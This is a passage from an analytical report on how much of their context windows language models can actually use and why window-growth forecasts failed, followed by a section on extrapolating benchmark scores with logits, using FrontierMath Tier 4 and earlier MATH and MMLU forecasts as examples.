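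That result overstates the model's failure, because some of the added statements gave a different code for the same river and the question offered no way to tell which was right. Inputs of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 of these contradictions on average. A perfect reader who found every code and picked one at random would pick the recorded answer about 1 time in 51. The model's probability for that answer typically fell by a factor of about 117, so a good part of the loss comes from a question that nobody could answer reliably. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens that had no contradiction, accuracy was at least 97%, even with other secret codes present. Every competing input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how much harm similar but consistent statements do in long inputs.

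Liu also measured the attention left on the correct statement. That attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. The result fits the dilution account, but Liu didn't alter the attention directly, so the link might not be causal.

Tests with more natural distractors find smaller effects. *MUDDLE* (2026) gave GPT-5 mini extra documents of matched length, either on-topic or random. The on-topic documents did more harm than the random ones, which did hardly any, but the difference was small and varied between models. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) also found that the choice of distractors affected accuracy when the length stayed at about 20,000 tokens.

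### Whether length alone does harm

Most comparisons of long and short inputs can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. Hong and colleagues' shortened chat histories, for example, contained fewer distractors as well as fewer tokens. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that cutting text can also remove evidence the model needs. This would make shorter inputs look worse than they are.

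Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They took ordinary problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and coding, put the facts at the start and the question at the end, and inserted filler between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy at solving them was 24.2% lower than without filler.

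A model that can recite a passage may still not give it enough attention while solving the problem. Du and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments without distracting text. When they used blank spaces as filler, both open models they tested still lost at least 7% on every task at 30,000 tokens. When they masked the filler, which kept the facts equally far from the question but stopped the model from attending to the filler, Llama lost 21.1 points on general knowledge and 50 on coding. Dilution of attention can't have caused these losses, because masked tokens get no attention weight.

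This seems to contradict Liu, who found that 32,000 tokens of neutral text cost nothing. But Du's models had to solve problems, while Liu's only had to copy a number. The fillers also differed. Liu repeated the masking experiment and got similar losses on general knowledge, but masking also cost 46 points on the copying task, where the same text left visible cost none. Hiding 30,000 tokens creates a gap in the positions that models never meet in training, so masking may measure unfamiliarity instead of length. Blank spaces have the same weakness. Here are Liu's results for Qwen2.5 1.5B on general-knowledge questions with 4,096 tokens of filler:

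| Filler | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5 |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9 |
| Blank spaces | 36.0 |

Blank spaces, which Du and colleagues chose as the least distracting filler, did by far the most harm. But 4,096 tokens is short, and Liu didn't test visible neutral text on these questions at greater lengths. Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning.

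Gao and colleagues' results suggest that length itself somewhat reduces accuracy, even on fact-finding tasks. They shortened inputs from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 while keeping the share of on-topic distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the inputs got shorter, and at each length it was nearly the same for all three shares. A 27,000-token input with 80% distractors contains about 22,000 distractor tokens, close to the 26,000 in a 131,000-token input with 20%, yet models did better on the shorter input. Gao and colleagues also found that the extra filler attracts little attention, so a plausible explanation is that training rarely covers such long distances between tokens.

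One experiment could reconcile these findings by giving the same models a copying task and a reasoning task at 30,000 tokens and more, with ordinary neutral text left visible. If copying stayed perfect while reasoning got worse, that would indicate that length hurts reasoning. If both held up, the losses in Du's tests with blanks and masks would mostly reflect strange inputs, and the losses with essays would reflect distraction.

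The experiment would also need stronger models, because the effect seems smaller in them. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on arithmetic and 1.0 on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on arithmetic. *GraphNIAH* (2026) reports results for newer models at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at all three lengths, and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 71% to 64% to 60%. Neither model's change was statistically significant, and the type of distractor made no obvious difference. But these tests started at 200,000 tokens, so they can't show how much accuracy the models had already lost by then.

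When a model can find the relevant text in a long input, a simple remedy is to have it recite that text and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. Du and colleagues tried this with Mistral 7B on arithmetic problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, and its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

### What training on long windows costs

Training on longer text could help with several of these problems, but it may make models worse on short inputs. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of long books, changing only the window, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. On short inputs, scores on language understanding and on questions answered from memory peaked at windows of around 2,000 tokens and declined after that. Prediction of ordinary text was best at around 8,000.

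They attribute this to the model having less need to store facts in its parameters when its window holds plenty of relevant text. A control experiment supports this. When they filled the long windows with unrelated 512-token pieces from different books, performance was nearly the same at every window size, so length itself wasn't responsible.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions that came with eight documents. Models trained with relevant documents did better than models trained with irrelevant ones when the test supplied helpful documents, but scored 3.7 to 7.5 points lower when it supplied only irrelevant documents.

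This loss of base ability can lower a model's scores at every length without making them fall faster as inputs grow. It may also be smaller in commercial models, which train on far more than 10 billion tokens. But Uzunoglu and colleagues report that in two released model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, the long-window versions score lower on standard short tests than the short-window versions, despite additional training. That comparison can't separate the effect of the window from other changes in training.

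### Which causes should fade

Rare distances and badly stretched windows are mostly training problems. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) counts undertrained positions among the fundamental limits of language models, but STRING recovered much of the loss just by relabelling distances. Developers can also train beyond the window they advertise. In training texts of 2 million tokens, a distance of a million occurs half as often as the distance between neighbouring tokens, while in texts of a million tokens it hardly occurs at all. The losses from blanks and masks are probably training problems too. If these causes account for most of the gap, usable length should catch up with the window as developers spend more on training with long texts, and the gains at a million tokens in 2026 are consistent with that.

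Dilution follows from the architecture, because softmax never gives a token zero weight. Training can widen the gap between the attention scores of relevant tokens and the rest, but the gap needed grows with length. Sharpening attention after training doesn't seem to work. When Gao and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell, probably because the rest of the model had been trained with the usual weights.

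Developers can change the architecture, though. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with the entmax function, which can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. A fixed number of relevant tokens then keeps a constant weight however long the input gets. A model can also attend only to the k highest-scoring tokens, which limits how thinly its attention can spread. *DashAttention* (2026) shows that some existing designs reintroduce the dilution when choosing those tokens, and proposes a version that avoids this.

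Competition depends only partly on training or architecture. Better models can learn to separate the right passage from near misses, but longer inputs usually contain more near misses, and sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to identify the right passage. Even conventional search, which has no dilution, found the right document among 10,000 candidates for only a fifth of the web queries. This part of the gap depends on the documents people put into the window, so it could persist even in a model that reads every position equally well.

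## Testing the context window trend against what followed

More training should remove some causes of the gap between context window and usable length, but others may persist. Only measurements over time can show how context window and usable length have changed relative to each other. Epoch AI recorded both for models released between May 2023 and June 2025, and companies have since released enough models to test whether the trends it found continued.

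### Two series from one dataset

Epoch AI collected the context windows and release dates of 123 models and selected those whose windows were among the ten longest at release, a looser definition of the frontier than the single longest window. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window size against release date. The fit implies that windows grew about 30-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 10-fold to 50-fold from 1,000 random resamples of the data.

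The other series is L80, the input length at which a model's accuracy falls to 80%. Epoch AI used two tests, Fiction.liveBench and the two-needle version of MRCR. For each model, it fitted a line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length on each test, found where each line crosses 80%, and averaged the two lengths. Only 30 models had results on both tests. For models with results on one test, Epoch AI estimated the missing length from the known one, although the lengths on one test explain only 37% of the variation in the other.

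By the same ten-longest rule, L80 grew 3,000-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 200-fold to 20,000-fold. Epoch AI concluded that the ability to use long inputs was probably growing faster than context windows, but that the rate was hard to estimate.

The ten-longest rule probably inflates both rates, because the first ten models in each series qualify automatically and low points at the start make the fitted line steeper. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo counts as a frontier model with 4,000 tokens, although a version of GPT-4 with the same release date has 32,000. In the L80 series, Qwen Turbo qualifies with 57 tokens.

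Following only the record avoids this problem, but the resulting growth rate depends heavily on one model release. The longest L80 rose from 6,855 tokens in September 2024 to 876,930 in June 2025, a 128-fold gain in just over eight months, or roughly 1,000-fold a year. Without the Gemini 2.5 Pro release that set the last value, the record is about 142,000 tokens and the rate drops to roughly 100-fold a year.

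### Did larger windows go with better use?

A shopper in June 2025 might have hoped that models with larger windows at least handled longer inputs. Epoch AI's table has 51 entries with an L80, a few of them for the same model at different settings. Grouped by window, they look like this:

| Context window | Entries | Lowest L80 | Median L80 | Highest L80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 128,000 | 20 | 30 | 690 | 14,700 |
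| 200,000 | 12 | 530 | 7,100 | 125,900 |
| 1 million or more | 19 | 57 | 2,400 | 876,900 |

The middle group has the highest median. Models with the largest windows had some of the best results but also some of the worst, partly because companies gave million-token windows to small, cheap models such as GPT-4.1 nano, whose L80 was 91 tokens.

Meta's Llama 4 Scout had by far the largest window, at 10 million tokens, and an L80 of 464. OpenAI's o3 came out eleven days later with a window of 200,000 tokens and an L80 of about 126,000. Anyone who chose between them by window size would have picked Scout, whose L80 was less than 1% of o3's.

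The amount of reasoning seems to matter more. Four models in the table have an extra entry labelled "8k", which presumably means a budget of 8,000 tokens for reasoning before the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 has an L80 of 13,500 with this label and 2,600 without it. For one release of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures are 142,000 and 18,400. Across the four models, the setting made L80 four to eight times as large while the window stayed the same.

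L80 is a noisy measure, though. Two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same March version number, yet one has an L80 of 122,500 and the other 13,600. Small differences in accuracy can produce gaps like this when accuracy falls slowly with length. For example, a model that scores 86% at 8,000 tokens and loses two points with each doubling of length has an L80 of 64,000. If it scored two points higher at every length, its L80 would be 128,000.

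Averaging the two tests adds to the problem because the longer length dominates. A model with an L80 of 20,000 tokens on Fiction.liveBench and a million on MRCR would average 510,000, which is far from its result on either test. Fiction.liveBench also stops at 192,000 tokens, so any longer L80 for that test is an extrapolation.

The result for the June release of Gemini 2.5 Pro depends heavily on the choice of test. Its L80 is 877,000, but on eight-needle MRCR the model scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens, the shortest length Epoch AI mentions. Epoch AI chose the two-needle version because more models had results on it and their scores were more spread out, and it describes its measure as "far from the ultimate test of all long-context abilities".

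Tenfold errors would change the order of many models in the table, but they can't explain the 270-fold gap between Scout and o3. Among models compared at one date, window size was therefore a poor guide to usable length.

### Extending the window trend to November 2026

Google's and OpenAI's leading models had context windows of about a million tokens in June 2025. At 30-fold growth a year, that would have grown to about 140 million by 17 November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate gives a range of 28 million to 290 million.

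GPT-6.2 Astra accepts 1.05 million tokens. The central forecast was too high by a factor of about 130, and even the lowest was too high by a factor of 27. The "no change" baseline was off by 5%.

Other companies stopped at about the same window size. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists windows of a million tokens for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.2, and 256,000 for Kimi K2.6. The technology site allthings.how gives a million for Claude Opus 4.7. A few models accept more, such as SubQ Savant with four million, a seventh of the lowest forecast. Scout's 10 million, already available when the forecast period began, is about a third of that forecast.

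The stall had begun before Epoch AI fitted its line. Its table shows the longest window rising from 8,000 tokens in May 2023 to 2 million in May 2024, a 250-fold gain in one year. Over the next twelve months, only Scout exceeded 2 million, and Google's newest model dropped back to 1 million. A straight line through both years averages a steep climb with a near-plateau, so it kept rising 30-fold a year after most companies had stopped lengthening their windows.

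A forecaster who had studied older technologies would at least have drawn a much wider range. Epoch AI's interval covers only uncertainty about the slope, and leaves out the new shocks that arrive during the forecast period. In Farmer and Lafond's data, a technology's yearly noise was about 0.8 times its drift at the fast end. If that ratio held for windows, whose drift was ln 30 = 3.4, K would be about 2.8. With two years of data and a horizon of 1.45 years, their formula then gives a standard deviation of

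2.8 × √(1.45 + 1.45²/2) ≈ 4.5

in logarithmic terms, or a factor of about 90 in either direction. The one-standard-deviation range runs from 1.6 million tokens to 12 billion, and the true value lies just below it. None of their technologies grew nearly this fast, so the ratio may not carry over. But if it did, a miss by a factor of 130 was unremarkable, and the forecast contained almost no information.

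Kai Williams did much better. In *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, published by the newsletter Understanding AI at the end of December 2025, Williams gave an 80% chance that frontier models' context windows would stay around one million tokens during 2026. The main evidence was that Anthropic had kept its default window at 200,000 tokens since November 2023, GPT-5.2's 400,000-token window was smaller than GPT-4.1's one million, and Google's largest window had shrunk. Williams also argued that larger windows strain the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, and that smaller ones were cheaper and just as effective for most tasks.

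With less than a month of 2026 left, the prediction looks right for general-purpose models. It was also close to a forecast of no change, and a single success at 80% confidence is only modest evidence of skill. Still, Williams was right here to give more weight to the latest two years than to the overall slope.

Individual companies' context windows did grow in 2026. The window on OpenAI's current model went from 400,000 tokens to 1.05 million, and the window on Anthropic's flagship rose to a million. Both companies were catching up with what Google had reached in February 2024. A chart of average windows would therefore show substantial growth that year, even though the largest window barely grew.

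Some people drew conclusions about capability from the context window trend. In an essay on very long inputs, Epoch AI estimated that a million tokens holds about half an hour of screen recordings from computer work, while 10 billion would hold eight months. About 40 million tokens of text and audio might be enough for several months of work experience, and a model with that much in its window could perhaps learn a job as a new employee does. Epoch AI wrote that this could come very soon if windows kept growing at even a fraction of the 30-fold annual rate. At the full rate, windows would have reached 40 million tokens around July 2026 and 10 billion in early 2028. The essay also named cost as a bottleneck, and cost turned out to matter.

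### Better use of the same million tokens

While windows stayed at a million tokens, some models became far better at using them. The clearest series is eight-needle MRCR, the version on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had done badly in 2025. Scores are percentages:

| Model | At about 256,000 tokens | At up to 1 million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 26.3 | R&D World |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 36.6 | thezvi, besthub.dev |
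| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | 78.3 | allthings.how |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 32.2 | allthings.how |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 | OpenAI |

OpenAI reports its two latest results for ranges of input length, 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 512,000 to a million, so its figures in the first column cover somewhat longer inputs than the others. It also reports each model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort. The figure for Gemini 3 Pro comes from Google's own evaluation card, according to R&D World.

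The 36.6% score for GPT-5.4 comes from a weak source, besthub.dev's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, which describes it first as the result at a million tokens and then as an average over inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The second description is very unlikely to be right, because GPT-5.4 scored 79.3% at 256,000 tokens, according to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 2*. OpenAI's gain from 73.8% to 96.3% doesn't depend on the 36.6% figure.

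OpenAI's three models all had a window of 1.05 million tokens. At the longest inputs, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, fell short of a perfect score by only a seventh as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. The window stayed the same size, so a larger window can't have caused this improvement.

Besthub.dev also gives scores at a million tokens of 25.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 65.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In early 2026, a year after Epoch AI's data end, a shopper comparing models that could all accept about a million tokens would have found scores ranging from about 26% to 78%.

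Willison suggested that OpenAI may have "vanquished" a long-standing challenge. On MRCR it nearly has, so that test will soon stop distinguishing between the best models. But Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did far worse on GraphNIAH at similar lengths. Neither is the strongest model its company has released since, so better models may do well on GraphNIAH too.

### A new model that did worse

Progress at Anthropic was less steady. Its earlier models had done poorly at a million tokens. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports scores of 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76% for Opus 4.6 (slightly below the later figure in the table). Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 listed long-context reasoning among the model's strengths, but Opus 4.7 fell to 32.2% with the same million-token window.

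Allthings.how took the comparison from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, so the fall didn't come from outsiders testing the two models differently. As Thezvi understands it, Opus 4.6 earned its score with a very large reasoning budget, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. That is plausible, given how much L80 rose with the "8k" setting in Epoch AI's data. If Thezvi is right, part of the apparent improvement in reading came from using more tokens per answer and was lost when the settings later changed.

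Opus 4.7 was more useful for many tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real reported bugs, rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. Anthropic also reported that the model was better at keeping notes in files across sessions, so new tasks needed less context at the start. Its context window did not change and its MRCR score fell sharply, so neither measure reflected these improvements, which programmers would probably have welcomed.

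Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, lists only one long-context test, GraphWalks, in which a model traces links between nodes named with meaningless codes. Opus 4.7 had scored 58.6% on one version of that test with inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens. Anthropic may have good reasons for preferring GraphWalks, but the card doesn't show whether the MRCR score recovered. A series that depends on sellers' reports can end after a bad result, and independent testers would need to continue it.

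### How long usable length took to catch up

A defender of the window trend could reply that usable length follows the window after a delay. Google offered the first million-token window in February 2024, with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The time until a model could use about that much text depends on the test:

| Test and pass mark | First model to reach about 1 million tokens | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one out-of-place sentence | Most models pass up to their full window | Little or none |
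| L80, on stories and two-needle MRCR | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 (877,000, partly extrapolated) | About 16 months |
| Eight-needle MRCR, 75% | Claude Opus 4.6, by March 2026 | At most 25 months |
| Eight-needle MRCR, 80% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About 31 months |
| GraphNIAH, 80% | Not GPT-5.6 Luna or Gemini 3.8 Flash | Unknown |

Raising the pass mark on MRCR by five points adds about half a year to the lag, because no model in the table above scored between 78.3% and 96.3% at a million tokens. A single lag for "usable context" therefore means little unless the forecaster names the test and the pass mark. The lags also describe the best model on each test, and most models with million-token windows in 2025 had an L80 far below a million tokens.

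Epoch AI's data allow a rough check on whether the lag is stable. Claude 2 had a window of 100,000 tokens in July 2023, and the first L80 above 100,000 came 20 months later, in March 2025. At a million tokens, the lag was about 16 months, if an L80 of 877,000 is close enough. So a forecast that L80 would reach the window's level in a year and a half to two years would have been about right at both sizes.

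The rule fails at the next step. Scout's window reached 10 million tokens in April 2025, so a 20-month lag predicts that a model will be able to use 10 million by December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra accepts only about a tenth of that in a single request. The lag was useful only while other companies were making full use of a window size they had already adopted.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 both had context windows of a million tokens, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had an L80 of 877,000 while GPT-4.1's was only 2,400. The large window made Gemini's L80 possible, but a model also needs better training or more reasoning to use the extra room.

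Extending the usability trend would have produced an even worse forecast than extending the window trend. At 3,000-fold a year, an L80 of 877,000 tokens in June 2025 would have grown to nearly 100 billion by November 2026. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's interval gives almost 2 billion. Both figures are impossible for models that accept a million tokens. Epoch AI didn't make this forecast, and it warned that less than a year of data made the rate uncertain, but the example shows that even a forecaster who measures usable context has to allow for the limit set by the window.

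### Cost and the choice to stop at a million

Companies could have offered larger windows. Epoch AI's essay notes that Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but did not release it because it was too expensive to run. The headline figure therefore depends on what a company thinks customers will pay for.

Long inputs are expensive because a model consults the stored information for earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. That takes time, and the stored information also fills memory that could otherwise serve other customers. Belcak and colleagues measured the effect on rented Nvidia H100 chips at $3.85 an hour. Writing a token cost more when the chips handled inputs of up to 256,000 tokens than when they handled up to 16,000:

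- 3.6 times as much for GLM 5.2
- 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6
- 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next

Customers often don't see this because many sellers charge the same price per token at any length. OpenAI's surcharge above 272,000 tokens makes part of the cost visible. The trend predicted a 140-million-token window. At GPT-6.2 Astra's long-input rate of $16 per million tokens, filling it would cost about $2,240 per request for the input alone. Few requests would be worth that much, and an agent may send hundreds during one job.

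But cost per token is falling, so it can't be the whole explanation. According to three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), a model reading a million tokens in 2022 would have needed more than 130 terabytes of chip memory on top of the memory for its parameters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, needs 890 megabytes. Part of that reduction came from a method that avoids storing a relevance score for every pair of tokens, and the rest came from compressing or sharing what the model keeps about earlier text.

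If memory grew in proportion to length, 140 million tokens would take about 125 gigabytes in DeepSeek's design, which would fit on two H100 chips. This estimate leaves out computing time, and not every model uses such a design. Even so, companies seem to have used much of the memory savings to make requests cheaper instead of making windows larger. That makes sense if customers gain little from a larger window, and by 2026 developers had several ways to do long jobs without one.

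### Working past the window

The simplest method is compaction. When a session nears its token cap, the model summarizes its progress, and the harness starts a fresh session with the original task and the summary. Belcak and colleagues tested how much this reduces accuracy by capping Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol far below their context windows. On software and terminal tasks, the caps ranged from 16,000 to 48,000 tokens.

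Across six benchmarks of long jobs, capping the context changed accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus and −3.3 to +4.4 points for Sol, compared with keeping the full history. For each model, accuracy fell by more than two points in at most 5 of the 22 combinations of benchmark and cap. Belcak and colleagues estimate that short sessions would make the work 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper, based on the running costs of open models because those of Opus and Sol aren't public.

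They then tried the extreme case, in which the model takes one action, updates its summary and starts again:

| Model and benchmark | Full history | One action per session |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6% | 84.3% |

The median task never needed more than 9,000 tokens at once. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so Sol's loss of 3.3 points amounts to three tasks and could easily be chance.

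These results are less impressive than they look because most of the tasks were fairly short. With the full history, the median task peaked at only 32,000 tokens for Opus on SWE-bench Verified and 18,000 for Sol. Under a 48,000-token cap, most tasks would have finished without a summary. The longest sessions reached 130,000 to 200,000 tokens, and the averages don't show how compaction affected them.

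For long documents, Belcak and colleagues stored the text in files and let the model search them and read selected parts. Compared with putting the whole input into the request, this changed scores on seven benchmarks by −0.4 to +40 points for Opus and +1 to +31 points for Sol. Some inputs held 500,000 tokens or more, while Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000, so its largest gains may partly reflect text that didn't fit. Sol's window is five times as large, so this explanation doesn't apply to most of its inputs.

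When Opus read selectively on LongBench v2, the total amount it read and wrote also stayed within roughly the same range for most questions, however long the document was. Selective reading works when the model can find the relevant passage by searching, but it works less well when that passage shares no words with the question, as in NoLiMa.

### Keeping what a summary would lose

Belcak and colleagues illustrate a basic weakness of compaction with an agent that tosses a coin repeatedly and writes summaries of limited length. If the run is long enough, the summary will have lost the results of some tosses, so the agent can't reliably answer a later question about a particular one. Their remedy is to save the complete history outside the context window and let the agent search it.

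Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, tested this remedy with a plain-text log and an ordinary pattern search. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, separately with each of five ways of managing its context. On ContextBench, a test of recall from long streams of text, the searchable log reached 95% to 97%, while methods that discarded information got at most 21%. On research sessions with several questions, it beat summaries by only 8.8 points. A summary usually keeps the main findings of a research session, but it is unlikely to keep an arbitrary code that nobody has asked about yet. GPT-6 Astra takes the same approach in Codex, where it keeps notes and can search earlier windows.

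Another approach is to let the model decide what to keep in its context. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, put that context in a file that the model can edit like any other, by deleting old search results, correcting a running list or writing notes to itself. They set a limit of 32,000 tokens in their main comparisons. In one run, a model coordinating other agents on a mathematical problem updated a scoreboard 163 times while its context stayed between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens.

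On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, letting a model edit its own context raised accuracy by 11.4% over the best alternative and used 21.5% less computing. On software projects lasting 12 hours, it raised scores by 5% compared with using summaries and used 59% less computing. The accuracy advantage nearly disappeared when Shao and colleagues trained a small model for each method. The model that edited its own context scored 42.5% on BrowseComp-Plus, only 0.4 points more than the one that used summaries, though it needed 38.8% less computing. Much of the original gap may therefore have arisen because the models hadn't been trained to work with summaries.

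Cabral (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, compared automatic summaries with model-managed context at context limits from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, GPT 6.1 scored 21% on a document research test with automatic summaries and 56% when it managed its own context. So automatic compaction isn't always as harmless as it was in the tests by Belcak and colleagues. Models also differed widely in how often they used the new context controls and how much they deleted.

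Developers can also keep the model's internal record of earlier text instead of summarizing or rereading that text. *KVMem* (Yu, 2026) moves this record to ordinary memory and disk, then brings back the parts that seem relevant to the current step. A laptop with a 24-gigabyte graphics chip could then work with a million tokens of history on a model whose window is 256,000 tokens. On long software tasks, success rose from 43.8% with compaction alone to 48.4%.

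Window size still matters with these methods. Cabral found that careful management helped most at tight limits, which suggests that extra room can partly make up for poor management.

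## Extrapolating benchmark scores

Most companies stopped enlarging context windows at about a million tokens, but benchmark scores have kept climbing. Earlier scores have roughly predicted later ones, whether or not higher scores carry over to work. Most forecasts since 2021 were too low, and a few well-known ones were too high. The size of the error often depended on which curve the forecaster drew or which version of the test they followed.

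### Fitting a score that can't pass 100%

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks a model solves, so a straight line through rising scores eventually passes 100%. A straight line also fits poorly because scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. If a test has a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones, the scores of steadily improving models will rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

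To fit such a curve, forecasters convert each score p, written as a fraction, into its *logit*:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of a score p is L = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p/(1 − p) is the odds of solving a problem. A score of 50% has a logit of zero, and lower scores have negative logits. If the odds grow by the same percentage every month, the logit rises in a straight line. The forecaster extends that line and converts the result back to a score with p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

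Adding 0.69 to the logit doubles the odds. That takes a score from 2% to 3.9%, from 50% to 67%, or from 96% to 98%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% in a year and expects two more points next year is assuming that progress, measured in logits, will slow by about 40%.

### A worked example: FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of math problems from Epoch AI, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the hardest part, which now has 43 problems.

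When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, a logit of −2.94. GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, scored 83.0%, a logit of 1.59. The logit rose by 4.53 in 11 months, or 0.41 a month. Three more months at that rate would bring it to 2.82, or 94%. A straight line through the two percentages would have predicted 104%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, according to OpenAI.

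The forecast was off by about one problem. Epoch AI tests on the 41 of the 43 problems that aren't public, so 97.6% means 40 solved and 94% would be about 39.

But it looked only three months ahead, from a score that was already high. March 2026 is a harder starting point. Epoch AI gave the earlier scores in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

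| Date | Model | Score | Logit | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | −2.94 | Old |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | −1.90 | Old |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | −0.80 | Old |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | −0.49 | Old |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 1.59 | Revised |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3.71 | Revised |

From July to March, the logit rose by 0.31 a month. Extending that line gives 61% for June and 79% for September, both much too low. The logit rose more than twice as fast from March to June as it had before.

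Some of that jump came from the benchmark. On 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If the old set marked every answer to those 19 problems wrong, no model could have scored above 62% on it, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was already well over half of what was possible. A forecaster can allow for a ceiling c by using ln(p/(c − p)) instead of the ordinary logit. With c = 0.62, the same two scores from July and March give these forecasts for the sound problems:

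| Method, using data to March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 38% | 38% |
| Straight line | 50% | 63% |
| Logit, ceiling of 100% | 61% | 79% |
| Logit, ceiling of 62% | 82% | 93% |
| Actual score | 83.0% | 97.6% |

The last forecast is suspiciously accurate because it uses a ceiling that nobody knew in March. Some of the flawed problems may have been solvable anyway. If half of them were, the ceiling was 81% and the September forecast falls to 86%. Still, errors in a test can evidently hold scores down for months, and the rise in scores when someone fixes them can look like a burst of progress.

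The series has other breaks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, in November 2025, between the second and third scores in the table, it began giving models ten times as many tokens per problem because they were increasingly running out. OpenAI, not Epoch AI, reported the last two scores, taking each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old set. The access doesn't seem to have helped its models, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch AI had held back.

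### Forecasts beside outcomes

The best-known early test began in August 2021, when the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level), became the standard example of underestimated progress.

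For June 2022, the forecasters predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The earlier MATH score was 6.9%, so they expected its log-odds to rise by 0.67, but the rise was 2.61. On a third benchmark, which tested image recognition under deliberate interference, progress was somewhat slower than they expected.

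By chance, Google's Minerva model raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. If they had been scored a day earlier, a prediction of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. When records jump like this, scoring forecasts on a single date reveals little about a forecaster's skill. At least some forecasts for the next year were more accurate. Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023 were slightly too high on MATH, where the record reached 69.6%, and slightly too low on MMLU.

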